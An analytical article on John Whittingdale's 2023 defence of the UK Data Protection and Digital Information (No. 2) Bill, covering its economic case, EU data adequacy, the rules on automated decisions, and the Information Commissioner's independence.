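# John Whittingdale and the UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, 2023

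## The Bill and Whittingdale's case for it, 2021 to April 2023

The Sunak government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill in the House of Commons on 8 March 2023 to rewrite parts of the UK's data protection law after Brexit. The Bill would have relaxed the rules on automated decisions, reduced cookie consent banners, replaced the data regulator with a new body and given digital identity services a legal framework. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP since 1992 and a former culture secretary, argued for it as minister in committee in May 2023 and at report stage that November. The Bill lapsed before the general election of July 2024 without becoming law.

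Most of what the Bill would have changed is in the UK GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as Parliament kept it in domestic law when the UK left the EU. The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it. The UK GDPR covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable living person (the data subject). The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. When a bank keeps a record of a customer's payments, for example, the bank is the controller and the customer is the data subject. The bank needs a lawful ground, such as consent or a contract, for what it does with the record. The customer can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and object to some uses. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR) separately govern cookies and electronic marketing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the regulator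 for both.

A bill starts in the Commons with a first reading, which is a formality. At second reading, MPs debate whether to approve the bill in principle. A public bill committee, a small group of MPs, then goes through the text line by line, sometimes after hearing witnesses. At report stage the whole House can amend the committee's version, and after a short third reading the bill goes to the House of Lords. According to *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, a Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023), this bill had its second reading on 17 April 2023, eight committee sittings between 10 and 23 May, and its remaining Commons stages on 29 November.

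### Two bills and a change of minister

The Bill began with a government consultation in September 2021. Whittingdale, then Minister of State for Media and Data, left office the same month. The government introduced the first bill on 18 July 2022 and planned its second reading for 5 September, but pulled the debate just after the Conservative Party elected Liz Truss as its leader, so that ministers could reconsider the bill. On 8 March 2023, the government withdrew the first bill and introduced the second.

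Much of the new version's text was unchanged. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), an opinion from the body that checks the government's impact estimates, lists five amendments. The amendments widened the research exemptions to cover commercial research and cut record-keeping for organisations that handle low-risk data. They gave examples, including direct marketing, of the "legitimate interests" that let a firm use data without consent. They also let businesses keep using their existing arrangements for sending data abroad, and clarified when safeguards apply to decisions based on profiling.

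Julia Lopez was the minister at second reading. Whittingdale made his fullest case for changing the law in that debate, as a backbencher who did not have to speak for the government. In April the government announced, in *Ministerial Appointments* (2023), that he would cover Lopez's maternity leave when it began. He became Minister for Data and Digital Infrastructure on 9 May, according to the Internet Governance Forum's speaker profile, *Mr. John Whittingdale*, and was questioning the committee's first witnesses a day later. Lopez's leave ended on 20 December, according to the government's page for the *Minister of State for Media, Tourism and Creative Industries*, and Whittingdale's official biography, *The Rt Hon Sir John Whittingdale OBE MP*, also gives December as the month he left the post.

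### The April speech

In *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, Whittingdale (2023) mainly complained that GDPR makes the same demands of everyone, which burdens small firms. He recalled that the UK had opposed parts of the regulation before the EU adopted it in 2016, when the official assessment was that larger companies would benefit and smaller ones would face substantial costs. Ministers held back from outright opposition because officials told them they would lose influence. He said that smaller firms in particular complained of complexity, uncertainty and expense in the 2021 consultation. He wanted to keep GDPR but streamline it.

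Evidence supports the complaint, but suggests a smaller problem than he described. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cited a business survey in its impact assessment, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023). Some 16% of UK businesses found the ICO's guidance on the law unclear, and 53% of those, or roughly one in twelve of all businesses, had spent a disproportionate amount of time working out what it required. Lopez told MPs that micro and small businesses would save nearly £90 million a year in compliance costs.

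Whittingdale's fellow Conservative MP Kit Malthouse questioned those savings. In Streetguide's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), a transcript of the debate, he warned that even modest changes would send every small firm back for retraining. Lopez answered that a business compliant with GDPR would remain compliant under the new regime. That is true, but a firm that carries on as before saves nothing, and to save anything its staff must first learn what they can stop doing. DSIT's best estimate of one-off transition costs, £847 million, included the time organisations would spend getting to know the new rules.

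Labour's Lucy Powell added that firms would have to cope with the new rules on top of GDPR. Lawyers at Privacy World, a legal blog, thought the burden of complying with two diverging regimes would probably outweigh the benefits for many of the UK's most successful businesses. This seems right for exporters. But DSIT put the share of UK businesses that send or receive data internationally at about 10%, and most small firms would have had to follow only the UK rules. Whittingdale was talking about small firms, and his argument holds up best for them.

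His second theme was that privacy and innovation do not conflict. He argued that people who fear for their privacy will not share data, so the gains from sharing depend on protecting it. He cited covid, when sharing data had helped researchers develop vaccines, and agreed with a colleague that open banking (which lets customers share their account data with other firms) had shown the value of a trusted framework. The general argument is hard to fault, and few of the Bill's critics would dispute it, but they objected to the trade-offs in this Bill. Powell said that it made it easier for companies to refuse people's requests to see their own data and weakened protection against automated decisions. Tennison, in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*, a briefing from the campaign group Connected by Data, described it as trading citizens' data rights for "marginal and unproven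 economic benefits". Even the Regulatory Policy Committee, which rated the impact assessment fit for purpose, asked for more discussion of the potential trade-off between privacy and looser requirements on business. Whittingdale did not go through the clauses in April to show that the Bill itself supported both aims.

Whittingdale spoke briefly but enthusiastically about artificial intelligence. He said AI and automated decision-making would bring real benefits to consumers, although "safeguards must be built in". He acknowledged that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had found evidence of algorithmic bias, and said the law should protect against it. He did not say which safeguards he meant. The committee took up the clause on automated decisions in May.

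He also defended the powers the Bill gave to the Secretary of State. Technology moves fast, he said, so "to some extent, secondary legislation is probably the right way forward". Secondary legislation means rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Many of the regulations under this Bill would have come under the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses must vote to approve them. The opposition was uneasy mainly because Parliament can normally only accept or reject such rules, not rewrite them. Labour's Rebecca Long Bailey objected to "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers alter an Act by regulation, and gave the example of a power to decide whether automated systems needed meaningful human involvement at all. The pace of technology is a fair reason to leave technical detail to regulations, but a much weaker reason to leave them a question like whether humans must be involved.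 Whittingdale's phrase "to some extent" left it unclear where he would draw the line.

### What the billions covered

In March 2023, the government estimated that the Bill would bring a net benefit of £4.7 billion over ten years, in 2019 prices, within a range of £1.2 billion to £9.1 billion. Of the central figure, £2.2 billion would go to business and £2.5 billion to the public sector.

The Regulatory Policy Committee found that the Bill's main overall impact lay in its digital identity measures, which would let public bodies open their data for private firms to use in identity checks. Most of the Bill's estimated value came from these measures, although ministers talked about the Bill as a loosening of GDPR. The direct annual saving to business, mostly from lighter compliance, was £98.3 million. The estimated total changed little when the Bill was rewritten. The Committee's *Data Reform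 Bill* (2022) put it at £4,656.9 million for the first version, compared with £4,721.0 million for the second.

At report stage on 29 November, Whittingdale (2023), in *Part 2*, a speech on his website, told MPs that the government's amendments would together benefit the economy by £10.6 billion over ten years. This was a mistake, because DSIT's *Overview of expected impact of changes to the DPDI Bill* gives £10.6 billion as the combined benefit of the Bill and the amendments. The total is made up of the original £4.7 billion, £4.0 billion from a national register of underground pipes and cables, and £1.9 billion from giving the Department for Work and Pensions access to data held by banks and others to detect benefit fraud. Changes to police retention of biometric data added under £4 million. The amendments alone were worth £5.9 billion. So more than half of the November total was unrelated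 to the case he had made in April, and hardly any of the increase came from data protection reform as most people would understand it.

Neither figure took account of what would happen if the EU stopped recognising the UK's data protection law. DSIT estimated that separately, at £190 million to £460 million in one-off contract costs and £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. Over ten years, without discounting, the total is £2.3 billion to £4.7 billion. Lost export revenue is not the same as net social benefit, so one cannot simply subtract the losses from the gain. Still, the potential loss was of a similar order to the whole gain ministers were advertising in March, which is why the argument about the EU mattered so much.

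### Could the UK diverge and keep EU adequacy?

Adequacy is the European Commission's finding that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The Commission adopted two such decisions for the UK in 2021, one under GDPR and one for law enforcement, both due to expire in June 2025. In April 2023 Whittingdale agreed with the opposition that adequacy was worth having. He argued that the UK could diverge from GDPR to a limited extent and stay adequate, citing as proof New Zealand, which the EU recognises as adequate although its law is different.

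He was right about the legal standard, because the Commission asks whether protection is "essentially equivalent", not identical. But New Zealand's status shows only that some different laws pass the test. According to Privacy World's summary, opposition MPs worried that the Bill would let ministers amend the law by regulation, give them influence over the new regulator, and give the police and intelligence services more scope for surveillance. The comparison would answer those worries only if New Zealand's law had similar features, and he did not claim that it did.

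He also wanted the UK to strike more adequacy agreements of its own with countries outside the EU, which he called a great opportunity. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party warned that data about EU citizens could then pass through the UK to countries with which the EU has no agreement. The more freely the UK used its new power to approve other countries, the greater the risk to its own adequacy status with the EU would become. Whittingdale treated the two subjects as unconnected in his speech.

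Whittingdale drew attention by saying that losing adequacy would not be "a complete disaster". Companies could fall back on standard contractual clauses, model terms that a sender and a recipient of data write into their contracts, though he said this would be "a little more complicated". Privacy World took him to be dismissing the concern, which is a bit unfair, since he had just said there was clearly a value in a general agreement. But he understated the cost. Monaghan cited an estimate of £1.6 billion in legal fees alone. DSIT's own figure for the contracts was far lower, though it added the yearly loss of exports. On 10 May, Whittingdale asked one of the committee's witnesses, the data transfer specialist Vivienne Artz, what advantage adequacy had over the alternatives. She told him that model clauses were very often "an expensive paperwork exercise" and that the present process was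 difficult and time-consuming.

The best evidence for Whittingdale's case came that same morning from John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner. Edwards had earlier been New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, so he had dealt with the European Commission as a regulator from a country whose law differs from the EU's. When Whittingdale asked whether anything in the Bill might put adequacy at risk, Edwards said he did not believe so. He pointed out that New Zealand, Israel and Canada all lacked many features of GDPR and had kept their status, and that the Bill preserved an independent regulator and the essential rights. He saw no "realistic prospect" of a negative review. His opinion was informed, and it went further than the New Zealand analogy because it was about the Bill itself. But he was predicting another body's decision, the Bill would restructure his own office, and, according to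 Lopez, he strongly supported it.

DSIT was more guarded in its impact assessment. The department gave the government's view that reform was compatible with adequacy, but acknowledged that the risk of the EU revoking its decision "increases" as the UK diverges from GDPR.

Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat with many science-based firms in her Oxford constituency, pressed the point at report stage on 29 November. She asked whether the department had assessed the risk of diverging, what it would cost businesses, and who would pay. Whittingdale said that the government did not wish to put adequacy at risk and was confident that nothing in the Bill did so. He gave no figures, though his department had published figures some eight months earlier. Moran picked up on the word "wish" and asked for a guarantee that there would be no deviation that made a material difference to businesses on adequacy.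 Whittingdale guaranteed only that there was "nothing in the Government's proposals that we believe puts data adequacy at risk".

Moran had asked about an outcome, but by saying "we believe" Whittingdale vouched only for the government's opinion. No British minister could have guaranteed the outcome, because the decision belongs to the European Commission alone, and he would have done better to say so. Instead he said that the expert witnesses in committee and "all those we have consulted, including the Information Commissioner" shared the government's view. The witnesses had testified in May, before the government drafted the amendments that MPs were debating that day. As for those consulted, Lopez had told the House in April that ministers were in constant contact with the Commission, and later in the same debate Powell had said that the EU itself thought the Secretary of State's new powers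 might put the agreement in doubt.

The Commission never ruled on the Bill, which lapsed first. It instead assessed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which a later government passed in the Bill's place. After a six-month extension to allow for that assessment, the Commission renewed both UK decisions on 19 December 2025, until 27 December 2031 (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) gives the reasoning, which supports Whittingdale on the general principle that the standard does not require "a point-to-point replication of Union rules". The Commission also accepted several changes that the 2023 Bill had proposed in some form, including a new regulator and looser rules on automated decisions.

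That gives some support to his confidence about the Bill, but it is far from proof, partly because the 2025 Act was milder. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn describes the Act as less far-reaching than some of the previous government's proposals, and says this was partly to keep adequacy. The critics' worries also remained. The European Commission singled out three things to watch: ministers' powers to fill in the law by regulation, the working of the restructured regulator, and the UK's rules on sending data to other countries. If UK protection slips, the Commission can set a deadline of up to three months to fix the problem and then move to suspend the decision. As an example of what would trigger this, it gives the problem Monaghan had raised in April 2023, data passing onward from the UK to a third country without adequate safeguards.

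## Automated decisions in committee and at report, May to November 2023

Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, in which no human plays a meaningful part, if they are significant, meaning they have a legal or similarly weighty effect on a person. Turning down a job application would normally count, whereas recommending a film would not. An organisation can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, put their side and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for special category data (sensitive information such as health, ethnicity or political opinions), which the organisation can use only with explicit consent or for a reason of substantial public interest with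 a basis in law.

Clause 11 of the Bill would have replaced this article with four new ones, 22A to 22D. (It was clause 12 by November and clause 14 in the Lords.) Article 22A defined a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B kept a restriction much like the old one, but only for decisions that used special category data. For all other personal data, the three grounds disappeared, and an organisation could rely on any of the usual lawful grounds for using data, including in most cases its own legitimate interests.

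Article 22C set out four safeguards in return. The organisation had to give people information about its decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D let the Secretary of State change parts of the scheme by regulation. In Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023), a transcript of the committee's session on 16 May, Whittingdale said ministers could specify what did or did not count as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect. They could also add safeguards, and amend but not remove the existing ones.

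Police forces would have had a parallel set of rules, which applied only to decisions that harmed the person concerned. Forces could have set the safeguards aside where necessary, for instance to avoid obstructing an inquiry, provided that a human reconsidered the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

### The case for wider grounds

Whittingdale argued that article 22 allowed automated decisions only in a narrow set of circumstances. He said wider grounds and clear safeguards would "boost confidence that the responsible use of this technology is lawful" and remove barriers to using data. He gave no example in that debate of a useful decision that article 22 was preventing. His argument about confidence is also hard to reconcile with the drafting, because the clause left its central term, meaningful human involvement, for regulations and guidance to fill in.

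Whittingdale had better support from a witness, Bojana Bellamy, who runs the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members. On 10 May he asked her whether the EU might follow the UK's approach. She replied that machines would take more and more decisions, and that a prohibition with exceptions for consent or contract was "really unrealistic". She thought it mattered more that people had visible rights to know that AI was involved, make representations, contest the decision and demand human review. She had hoped the Bill would go further and recognise a legitimate interest in using data to train algorithms not to discriminate.

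Bellamy's point about realism is serious, because a rule protects nobody if organisations cannot follow it. But most of the rights she praised were already in the UK GDPR. The Bill made a modest improvement by stating them more prominently and applying them whatever ground an organisation relied on. Its main change was to the precondition that an organisation have one of three particular reasons for leaving a decision to a machine.

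### A rejected job applicant under both regimes

Stephanie Peacock, who led for Labour on the committee, gave an example of what this meant in practice, taken from written evidence that Tennison had submitted two days earlier. In it, a profiling company collects mental health data from volunteers and builds a model that predicts mental health conditions from social media feeds. From those predictions it estimates how much time a person is likely to take off work. A recruitment agency runs its candidates through the model and rejects those likely to have long absences, without ever seeing their health records.

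Under article 22, the agency would probably have to bring a human into the decision or give up the model. If no recruiter looks at the rejections, they are solely automated, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. No law authorises the practice, and the agency would struggle to show that it had to scan people's social media to offer them a contract. The remaining exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given, and a jobseeker who expects that refusing will count against them can hardly give it freely.

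Under clause 11, the answer depends on whether the prediction is ordinary personal data or health data. If it is ordinary personal data, the agency can claim a legitimate interest in avoiding absences, weigh that against the candidates' interests, and reject people automatically. It must then give them information, listen to them and provide a human review if they ask. If the prediction is health data, article 22B applies and the agency faces roughly the same restrictions as before.

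There is a good argument that it is health data, because a prediction that a named person probably has a mental health condition is information about that person's health, even if it is wrong. But Peacock assumed that the stricter rule would not apply, and Whittingdale did not address the point. The Conservative Damian Collins asked about a similar case, in which a Facebook user received an advert because the platform had inferred their sexual orientation. Whittingdale said that the user could complain, ultimately to the Information Commissioner, but did not say whether such an inference is protected as special category data. Much of the candidate's protection under the Bill would have depended on this classification. It matters less under article 22, which requires the agency to have one of a few strong reasons whether or not the data is health data.

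### Are "decision subjects" already data subjects?

Peacock used the example to argue that data protection law gives rights to data subjects, but that algorithms trained on data about one group of people are increasingly used to draw conclusions about another. She proposed a new legal category, the "decision subject", defined as "an identifiable individual who is subject to data-based and automated decision making". Decision subjects would have had the clause 11 safeguards and the right to complain to the organisation, and the ICO would have had to consider their interests.

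Whittingdale replied that the category was unnecessary because decision subjects were "a sub-group of data subjects". He said that anyone identifiable from data an organisation held was a data subject, even if the organisation did not use their personal data to reach a decision about them.

Whittingdale was right about the job candidate. The agency knows who the candidate is and reads their social media feed, so it is using their personal data, even if the model was trained on other people's data. The law would therefore have recognised the candidate and given them all four safeguards, though the example does show a possible gap in the protection of sensitive information.

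Collins then asked about "lookalike" advertising, in which a platform finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. He asked whether someone reached in this way had the same rights as someone whose data the advertiser held. Whittingdale went a good deal further than he had before, answering that anybody affected by an automated decision based on another person's characteristics was "within the broader definition of a data subject".

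The law defines a data subject more narrowly, as an identifiable person to whom the data relates. The Bill's long title, on UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* page, also refers to "identified or identifiable living individuals". Courts have read "relates to" generously. Under European case law that the UK inherited, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. That would cover many people targeted by lookalike advertising, since the platform knows who they are, but not everyone affected by a decision.

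Peacock had already given a counterexample, in which a council or police force uses data about some residents of a neighbourhood to decide which roads to grit or where to send patrols. The decision also affects residents and visitors whose data the council or force never used and whom it could not identify. When she reminded Whittingdale of these residents, she said she was "not quite sure" that she agreed with his comparison. Labour's Chi Onwurah later asked him whether anyone could be a decision subject without being a data subject. He said no, because anybody affected by a decision based on data held about them becomes a data subject. This did not answer her question, which was about people with no data held about them. But he allowed for the possibility, saying that if such a situation did arise, "obviously it will need to be considered".

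Peacock's amendment had its own flaw. Her definition also required an "identifiable" individual, so it might not have covered the unidentifiable residents in her best example. Tennison had seen the problem and recommended a wider definition that covered any living individual for whom a decision is significant. Even with that definition, it was unclear what the residents would gain, because a gritting route may not be a significant decision for any one person, and a right to human intervention makes little sense when a decision covers a whole neighbourhood. Tennison also called for consultation and for organisations that could complain on people's behalf, which suit collective decisions better. Whittingdale could have made this case against the amendment, but he insisted that the law already covered everyone and so avoided the question of what to do about the people it missed. Peacock pressed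 the amendment to a vote and lost.

### Who would find out, and who would define the terms?

People can only contest a decision they know about. Peacock proposed requiring organisations to tell people about their rights in the same notice that told them about the decision. Carol Monaghan of the SNP wanted an express duty to tell people when an automated decision had been made. She was worried by the Bill's explanatory notes, under which the safeguards "may include" notifying people "where appropriate".

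Whittingdale agreed with the aim and said that article 22C already achieved it. He told MPs that people would receive information "as soon as is practicable" after a decision, including what they needed to contest it, and that the ICO would give guidance on the details. This was a helpful statement of intent, but article 22C required only "information about" decisions and set no deadline. His phrase closely resembles section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the Bill repealed. That section requires written notice as soon as reasonably practicable when an organisation takes an automated decision with legal authorisation. Whittingdale did not identify any harm the extra words would have done, and it is hard to see any if the government wanted people to have this information. Peacock's amendment failed in committee, and the SNP did not put its own version to a vote in November.

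Peacock proposed three steps before ministers could change the safeguards. The Secretary of State would publish an assessment of the effect on people's rights, particularly children's. The Information Commissioner would then publish a view with reasons, and the Secretary of State would reconsider. Whittingdale answered that clause 44 already obliged ministers to consult the Commissioner, and that regulations would be subject to the affirmative procedure. He was right about consultation, but Peacock also wanted the Commissioner's view published. Otherwise, MPs and peers could have had to vote on regulations they could not amend, with no guarantee of seeing that view.

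His assurance that ministers could not remove the safeguards offered limited protection, because the safeguards applied only to solely automated decisions and ministers could specify what counted as meaningful human involvement. If ministers specified in regulations that a quick glance at a screen was enough, decisions made that way would fall outside article 22C. The four safeguards would remain in the statute but cover fewer decisions. Peacock told him that letting the Secretary of State alone change something so fundamental went beyond future-proofing the Bill. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed that ministers should be able to add safeguards but not vary or remove them, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. That would have dealt with the third power, but ministers could still have reduced the number of decisions covered through their power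 to specify what counted as meaningful human involvement.

Peacock also wanted the ICO to write a statutory code on the terms "meaningful human involvement" and "similarly significant", with examples of what did and did not qualify. The code could have contrasted a real review with rubber-stamping. Whittingdale preferred non-statutory guidance, which the ICO could revise more easily. He said the terms depended heavily on context and that an absolute definition might exclude decisions that ought to be covered. But Peacock had asked for examples, not an absolute definition. The same clause also let ministers write definitions into regulations, to which his objection about context surely applied as well.

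### Dismissal by algorithm

Peacock used Uber as an example of rubber-stamping. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had recently upheld a finding that the company dismissed three UK-based drivers after an automated system flagged them for fraud. The court found that human involvement had been "not much more than a purely symbolic act", and the drivers won under the EU's version of article 22. Clause 11 would also have treated a purely symbolic review as no review, so it was no weaker on that point, provided ministers did not change the definition. But it would have let a company dismiss drivers automatically without relying on any of the three old grounds, as long as it offered the safeguards.

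Whittingdale answered that the appropriate regulator, "presumably, the special employment tribunal", would need to develop its own mechanism for such cases. This was one of his weakest replies, because an employment tribunal is a court that applies existing law to the claims people bring and does not write rules for employers. A tribunal would not have helped many drivers either, because only employees can claim unfair dismissal in the UK, and the Supreme Court had classed Uber drivers in 2021 as workers, who have fewer rights.

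Peacock's second case concerned Just Eat. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange had reported that the delivery company dismissed 11 couriers after an automated system flagged them for claiming waiting payments they had not earned. Location data showed they had stayed near the restaurants, usually in the car park, and they had all completed their deliveries. The disputed payments averaged £1.44.

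Peacock proposed ten principles for digital technology at work, drawn up with the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body. Workers would always know when an algorithm was in use and how it affected them, would have a say before their employer introduced it, and would get human review and a written explanation of decisions. The principles went well beyond clause 11, but the amendment would only have required the Secretary of State to "have regard to" them when making regulations. It would have placed no duty on Just Eat or any other employer, and Peacock called it a first step.

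Whittingdale said that clause 11 already gave workers information and human intervention, and that the wider problem also involved employment, human rights, and health and safety law. Onwurah said he was gently telling members off for using a data bill to address the problem while agreeing that legislation was needed somewhere. She asked when it would come, saying that MPs had heard similar arguments about online harms and there was still no law. Whittingdale, who had chaired the Commons culture committee when it called for online safety legislation in 2008, agreed that these things took "far too long".

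He then referred her to the government's AI regulation White Paper, which was out for consultation until 21 June. It proposed that existing regulators should each apply shared principles, including fairness, transparency and explainability, in their own fields. He said the Bill "looks at one relatively narrow aspect of the use of AI". Earlier that day, he had declined to discuss the government's wider approach to AI because it was outside the Bill's scope.

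Whittingdale's description was accurate, since Article 22 covers significant decisions about people that no human meaningfully takes, and most uses of AI do not involve such decisions. But it was less convincing as an answer to Onwurah. Article 22 was one of the few binding rules in UK law aimed specifically at automated decisions, and the Bill would have loosened it straight away. The White Paper offered principles that were still under consultation and that the government did not at first intend to put into law. Whittingdale was therefore asking MPs to relax the existing protection before they could see what would accompany it.

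### The critics and the votes of 29 November

Campaigners mostly objected to the loss of the three grounds. Public Law Project, a legal charity, said in *how the new data bill waters down protections* that the clause would "flip" the presumption against automated decisions, making some lawful that were currently unlawful. This is a fair description of the rule for ordinary personal data, and Whittingdale would not have disputed that the clause widened the lawful grounds. Legal Action Group's *new data legislation will weaken our rights* described the change as reversing the requirement for human oversight. That goes too far, because article 22 already allowed some decisions without human involvement, and the Bill kept the right to ask for human involvement.

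The Bill moved the work of protecting people against automated decisions from the organisation to the individual. Article 22 requires the recruitment agency to have a good enough reason before it automates its rejections, whereas the Bill would have left the candidate to find out about a rejection, understand it and challenge it. Tennison said that the Bill in general put too much of the burden of protecting rights on individuals. Whittingdale's replies in committee were nearly all about the strength of the safeguards and did not address this complaint.

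The digital rights campaign Open Rights Group argued more broadly in its *DPDI briefing for Report Stage* (2023) that data protection law shields the public from the growing use of algorithms in public services, policing and employment, and that the Bill would take away people's control over their data. At report stage Patrick Grady of the SNP quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The institute said that people harmed by AI already had poor means of redress, and that the Bill would "further erode the safeguards provided by underlying regulation".

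Grady moved to delete the clause and lost by 37 votes to 279. Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023) records that his support came from the SNP, Plaid Cymru, Alba, the Greens and independents. Labour did not join them, although Peacock had told the committee in May that she could not support the clause.

Labour instead tried to extend the safeguards to partly automated decisions. Its amendment would have added the words "or partly" after "solely", according to Streetguide's transcript of the day's debate, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023). Sir Chris Bryant, who had taken over from Peacock, argued for the amendment in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. He accepted that automated decisions could make services more efficient and that legislation could not get rid of the technology.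 But he said that algorithms could reinforce prejudice, and that people needed to be able to contest a significant decision and get a human review, however an organisation had reached the decision.

The government replied that partly automated decisions already had meaningful human involvement, so nothing more was necessary. Such decisions do have that involvement by definition, but the reply assumed that it could replace the other safeguards. A recruiter who genuinely considers each candidate may still rely heavily on a computer's score, and the candidate would have had no right under article 22C to know about the score or contest the result. Bryant's wording, however, was too broad. Almost every organisation uses software somewhere in its decisions, and "partly" could have covered a manager who sorted applicants in a spreadsheet. Clement-Jones later proposed a narrower version in the Lords,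 which would have placed extra duties on public authorities when automation played a meaningful part in a decision. MPs had only Bryant's version before them and rejected it by 273 votes to 195.

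## The regulator, cookies and digital identity, May to November 2023

The Bill would have replaced the Information Commissioner, a single person who legally holds all the regulator's powers, with an Information Commission run by a board. MPs said little about the board but argued about how far ministers could steer the regulator. Its independence matters because it oversees government departments and police forces, among others, and because the European Commission treats an independent regulator as essential to data adequacy.

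Clause 27 made it the regulator's principal objective to secure "an appropriate level of protection for personal data", taking account of the interests of data subjects, controllers and the wider public, and to promote public trust in the use of data. The regulator also had to consider, where relevant, innovation and competition, the prevention and prosecution of crime, and public and national security.

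Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* records that, in committee on the morning of 18 May, Onwurah asked how the Commissioner should understand the word "appropriate". Whittingdale said that was a matter for the Commissioner. His answer was reasonable for a minister who wanted an independent regulator, but it left open how much protection could be given up when it conflicted with innovation. He said the principal objective came first. Peacock called it a good starting point and regretted only that the added duties did not mention sustainability or the effect on society. The committee agreed the clause without a vote.

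### New powers, and complaints the regulator could refuse

The ICO could demand information from an organisation but could interview only people who agreed to attend. The Bill would have let it compel people to attend and answer questions, with protection against self-incrimination. The ICO could also have ordered an organisation to commission a report from an approved expert, for instance after a data breach that the organisation lacked the skills to explain. Whittingdale expected the regulator to use this power in only a small minority of investigations.

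Peacock supported both powers. She said the regulator would probably need interviews more than before, because the Bill cut the records that organisations had to keep. She also asked why the power to order reports was so wide, when the government's consultation had called them "technical" reports. Whittingdale did not explain the change. He relied on general safeguards, including published guidance, a duty to act proportionately and a right of appeal.

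The bill would also have let the regulator refuse a complaint if the person had not first made it to the organisation concerned, if the organisation had been handling it for less than 45 days, or if it was vexatious or excessive. Edwards had told Whittingdale on 10 May that the duty to investigate every complaint took up a lot of his office's resources. His colleague Paul Arnold wanted to put more of those resources into advising organisations on new and difficult questions.

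Ombudsmen normally expect people to complain to the organisation first, and the Bill obliged organisations to make complaining easier, for example by providing a form. Monaghan worried that small organisations would have to build an electronic one. Whittingdale did not think so, but said he would tell her if he was wrong. The change still added a step for people like the rejected job candidate in Peacock's example.

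### Could ministers set priorities for an independent regulator?

Clause 28 would have let the Secretary of State publish a statement of the government's priorities for data protection. The regulator would have had to take the statement into account, reply publicly and report each year on what it had done in response. Whittingdale stressed that the regulator would not have to follow the statement and could not apply it to a particular person, case or investigation. Parliament could have blocked a statement but would not have had to approve it.

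Peacock said that Open Rights Group and others feared the statement would expose the ICO to political direction, draw it into culture wars and leave it open to corporate capture or even corruption. She was more cautious, and accepted that the ICO's present strength might prevent the worst of this. But she wrongly said that the Commissioner must adhere to the priorities, when Whittingdale had just explained otherwise. Her better argument was that the ICO already consulted widely on its own published strategy, so ministers had other ways to make their views known.

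Whittingdale replied by quoting Edwards, the Commissioner. On 10 May, Peacock had asked Edwards whether the statement would affect his ability to act independently of political direction, and Edwards had answered, "No, I do not believe it will undermine our independence at all." Peacock reminded Whittingdale that this answer had surprised Laura Irvine, who spoke for the Law Society of Scotland later on 10 May. "Ms Irvine may have been surprised," Whittingdale said. "I have to say that we were not."

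It was a good line, but it did not address the disagreement. Edwards's evidence deserves weight, since his own independence was at stake and he knew how his office worked. But he could not vouch for how a future Commissioner would behave under a future minister, which was Peacock's main concern. A duty to explain oneself to the government every year may well make a regulator hesitate, even though it is not an order. By limiting the statement, Whittingdale answered the charge of direct control but did not address this softer pressure. The committee kept the clause by 9 votes to 6.

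### The veto that Whittingdale defended and then removed

The dispute over codes of practice was more serious. The ICO writes statutory codes on subjects such as data sharing and the design of online services for children, and courts must take them into account where relevant. Under the existing law, ministers had to put a finished code before Parliament, and either House could reject it. The Bill added an impact assessment and a panel of experts, which Labour welcomed. Clause 31 also required the regulator to submit the final version to the Secretary of State, who could refuse to approve it.

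The Secretary of State would have had to publish reasons for refusing a code, but the Bill did not limit the reasons or the number of refusals. A minister who thought a new children's code too expensive for technology companies could have sent it back until the regulator gave in. Peacock told the committee that almost every civil society group and trade association she had spoken to was worried about the veto. Most respondents to the government's own consultation had also opposed it. As a compromise, Peacock proposed that the Secretary of State could reject a code once but would then have to approve the revised version.

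Whittingdale called the veto "a final safeguard" and said it would be fully transparent. He argued that limiting ministers to one refusal would weaken democratic accountability. But Parliament already had the last word on codes. The veto would have shifted some of that control to the government by letting a minister stop a code from ever reaching Parliament.

He again quoted Edwards, the Commissioner, who had said that if a minister blocked a code, the ICO could still investigate organisations and find them in breach, whatever the minister thought of the law. That is true and important, but it concerns enforcement. The veto controlled guidance, and Edwards's point does not show that the regulator would have been free to give the guidance it thought right. Irvine had made this distinction, saying that her clients found the codes very useful and that a power to overrule them "must be seen as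 a limit on the Information Commissioner's independence". Peacock read this out to the committee, lost her amendment by 9 votes to 6, and lost by the same margin when she opposed the whole clause.

Six months later, at report stage on 29 November, Whittingdale announced that the government would remove the veto. He said ministers had "listened to concerns about the perceived impact of the approval powers" on regulators' independence. The Secretary of State could still recommend changes before a code went to Parliament, and the Commissioner would have to consider them but would not be bound by them. Whittingdale said the ICO supported the amendment. Bryant cheered aloud at the announcement, and in his closing speech Whittingdale thanked Labour for its support.

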